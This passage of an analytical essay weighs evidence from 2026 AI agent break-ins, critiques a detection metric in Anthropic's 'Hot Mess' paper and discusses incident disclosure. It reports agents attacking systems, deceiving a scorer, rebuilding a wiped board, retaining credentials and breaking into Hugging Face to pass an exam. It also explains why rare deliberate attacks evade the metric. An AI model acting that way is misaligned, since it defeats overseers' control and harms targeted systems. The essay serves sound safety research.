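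The team disputed RobertM's charge that the method ignores deceptive schemers. One member replied that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so it would show up as bias. But that depends on how often it acts. Suppose a model commits some forbidden act in a share p of its runs on one task. If each run scores 1 when it contains the act and 0 when it doesn't, the average error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherent share of the error is therefore 1 − p.

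Mythos 5 began its attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays. That gives an error-incoherence of 0.17, which is highly systematic on this measure. An attack that occurred at random in one run in 100 would score 0.99, however carefully the model had planned it. If something in the prompt triggered the attack, repeated runs of that prompt would reveal the bias, but testers would have to know which prompt to try. The method therefore detects consistent tendencies well but rare, deliberate acts poorly, and most of the break-ins in 2026 were rare.

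*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the result about run length. It suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the questions themselves will make answers vary more in longer runs, whatever model is answering. Comparing long and short runs on the same question doesn't remove this problem.

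*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test that would help explain why failures scatter. A tester takes runs that went wrong and repeats the safety instruction just before the harmful step. If the model now behaves, it had probably lost track of the instruction. In the remaining cases, the tester gives the model a way to ask for missing information. Misbehaviour that continues after both changes is more likely to reflect the model's dispositions. The essay predicts that little will continue, but nobody had run the experiment when it was published. AISI's edited prompt for Mythos 5 was a rough version of the reminder, and the attacks continued.

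Scattered behaviour also doesn't make a system weak. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the paper, that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. By that measure, a system that coherently uses 20 per cent of its 1,000 units of capability has an effective capability of 200, twice that of a fully coherent system with 100 units.

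Hägele and colleagues compared repeats of the same task, which is their study's biggest limitation for this question. To find a goal that a system carries from one task to another, researchers would have to compare errors across different tasks.

### The same evidence, two answers

Readers who accept every fact about 2026 can still favour either framing, depending on how they interpret the summer break-ins. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the agent framing and the normal-technology framing. If only one serious harm in five becomes public, a quiet record up to the end of June favours the normal-technology framing by 1.7 to 1. That lowers the reader's belief in the agent framing to 37 per cent before they consider the break-ins.

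Suppose such break-ins had a 30 per cent chance of happening under the agent framing and a 10 per cent chance under the normal-technology framing. They would then be evidence for the agent framing by a ratio of 3 to 1. But someone who blames negligence would expect badly sealed tests to cause trouble whatever AI is, and might raise the 10 per cent to 25, which would reduce the ratio to 1.2 to 1.

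| Reading of the break-ins | Odds after the quiet record | Ratio for the break-ins | Final odds | Belief in the agent framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit explains much of what happened | 1.7 to 1 against the agent framing | 3 | About 1.8 to 1 for it | 64% |
| Negligence explains most of it | 1.7 to 1 against the agent framing | 1.2 | About 1.4 to 1 against it | 41% |

The answer reverses at a ratio of 1.7, and the best figure is probably between 1.2 and 3. A ratio of 1.2 seems low because poor containment doesn't explain why agents rebuilt their board after OpenAI wiped it, or spent days trying to deceive a scorer. But 3 seems high because Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected reward hacking and careless companies. Neither ratio gives a result far from even odds, and a reader who had started at 20 or 80 per cent would stay on the same side of even odds with either one.

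Multiplying in a new ratio for every break-in would overcount the evidence. Five ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 2.5, enough to turn the negligence reading into 1.5 to 1 for the agent framing. Several of the break-ins shared a cause, such as a test environment from the same outside firm, so the five are closer to one observation than to five separate ones.

The break-ins also weaken the evidence from the quiet months. Developers disclosed several of them long after they happened, which suggests that the chance of a harm becoming public promptly is lower than the assumed one in five. If that chance is one in ten and the expected number of harms stays the same, the quiet record favours the normal-technology framing by only 1.3 to 1. On the negligence reading, the final odds are then 1.1 to 1 against the agent framing, which is nearly even.

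### Tests agreed in advance

People could avoid some of this argument by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. In a joint article in Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their co-authors called for metrics that could distinguish their two futures before either arrives, and said they were already working on some together. A reader asked in the comments what observable evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's view.

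Incidents may play only a small part in the answer, since both groups expect more misbehaviour in the next few years. They disagree mainly about whether progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates its own research, or be slowed by the need to learn from the real world. Testing that would mean measuring the pace of research and the spread of AI through the economy. Testing the agent framing would also require other participants, including people who deny that current systems have goals.

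*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out what divides people who worry about AI from people who don't. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together forecasters and subject experts who disagreed strongly, with 11 people in an "AI skeptic" group and 11 in an "AI concerned" group. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

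Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that neither group changed its view much after hearing the other's arguments. They disagreed mainly about the long-term future and which side had the burden of proof. Rosenberg (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

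The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 208 times the sceptics', so agreement would take a lot of evidence. An observation that favoured catastrophe by 3 to 1 would move the sceptics only from 0.12 to about 0.36 per cent. Even if the concerned group didn't move, the sceptics would need about five independent observations of that strength to catch up. A single break-in might be that informative about whether AI systems are agents, but probably not about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100.

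Both sides would be more likely to learn something from narrower questions, such as whether an outside investigator will establish by the end of 2027 that a model pursued the same unassigned goal in three unrelated tasks. If a supporter of the agent framing puts the probability at 30 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 2 per cent, a yes would favour the supporter by 15 to 1, while a no would favour the sceptic by only 1.4 to 1. Both would know how much each answer would count before anyone looked at the logs, and neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened.

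### What developers would have to publish

Developers hold most of the information that could settle these questions. To compare harm with capability, outsiders would need to know how many tasks each model had carried out, what access it had, and which safeguards were on. They would also need to know how many forbidden attempts the safeguards stopped, because if they counted only the successful ones, they couldn't tell whether a model had behaved well or had been blocked.

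For serious incidents, developers would need to release the full record of what the agent did, including anything it did after its task ended. That would show whether it kept passwords it no longer needed or started copies that kept running after the work was done. Investigators would also need to see messages between agents, because records from single agents aren't always enough. Another reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* worries that harmful coordination may not be obvious in any one transcript, and that one employee may be handling alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents.

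Developers would also need to publish what happened when they tried to correct the behaviour. The most useful experiment changes one thing at a time, first the instruction, then the sandbox, then whether the task is solvable. If the behaviour stops only when the system can no longer reach outside targets, the developer has contained it without changing what the system tries to do. If a clearer instruction stops it, a misunderstanding is more likely.

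To find out where the behaviour came from, researchers would need access to the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. It wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar conduct. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes, which could show whether a goal came from a particular set of rewards or has no such obvious source.

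Some of this material could help attackers or expose users' private data, so companies couldn't post all of it online. They could publish rates and let outside investigators examine the rest. But the investigators would have to be free to report what they found, because a company that counts its failures honestly will look worse than one that doesn't count them.

METR and Redwood Research had much less access than this when they studied the Hugging Face attack. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* pointed out that the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and a fixed list of seven questions, none of them about what else the agents would have been willing to do in slightly different circumstances. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for, but they couldn't question the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI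 had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but while it lasts, nobody can test whether the model would have broken into Hugging Face if it hadn't had an exam to pass.
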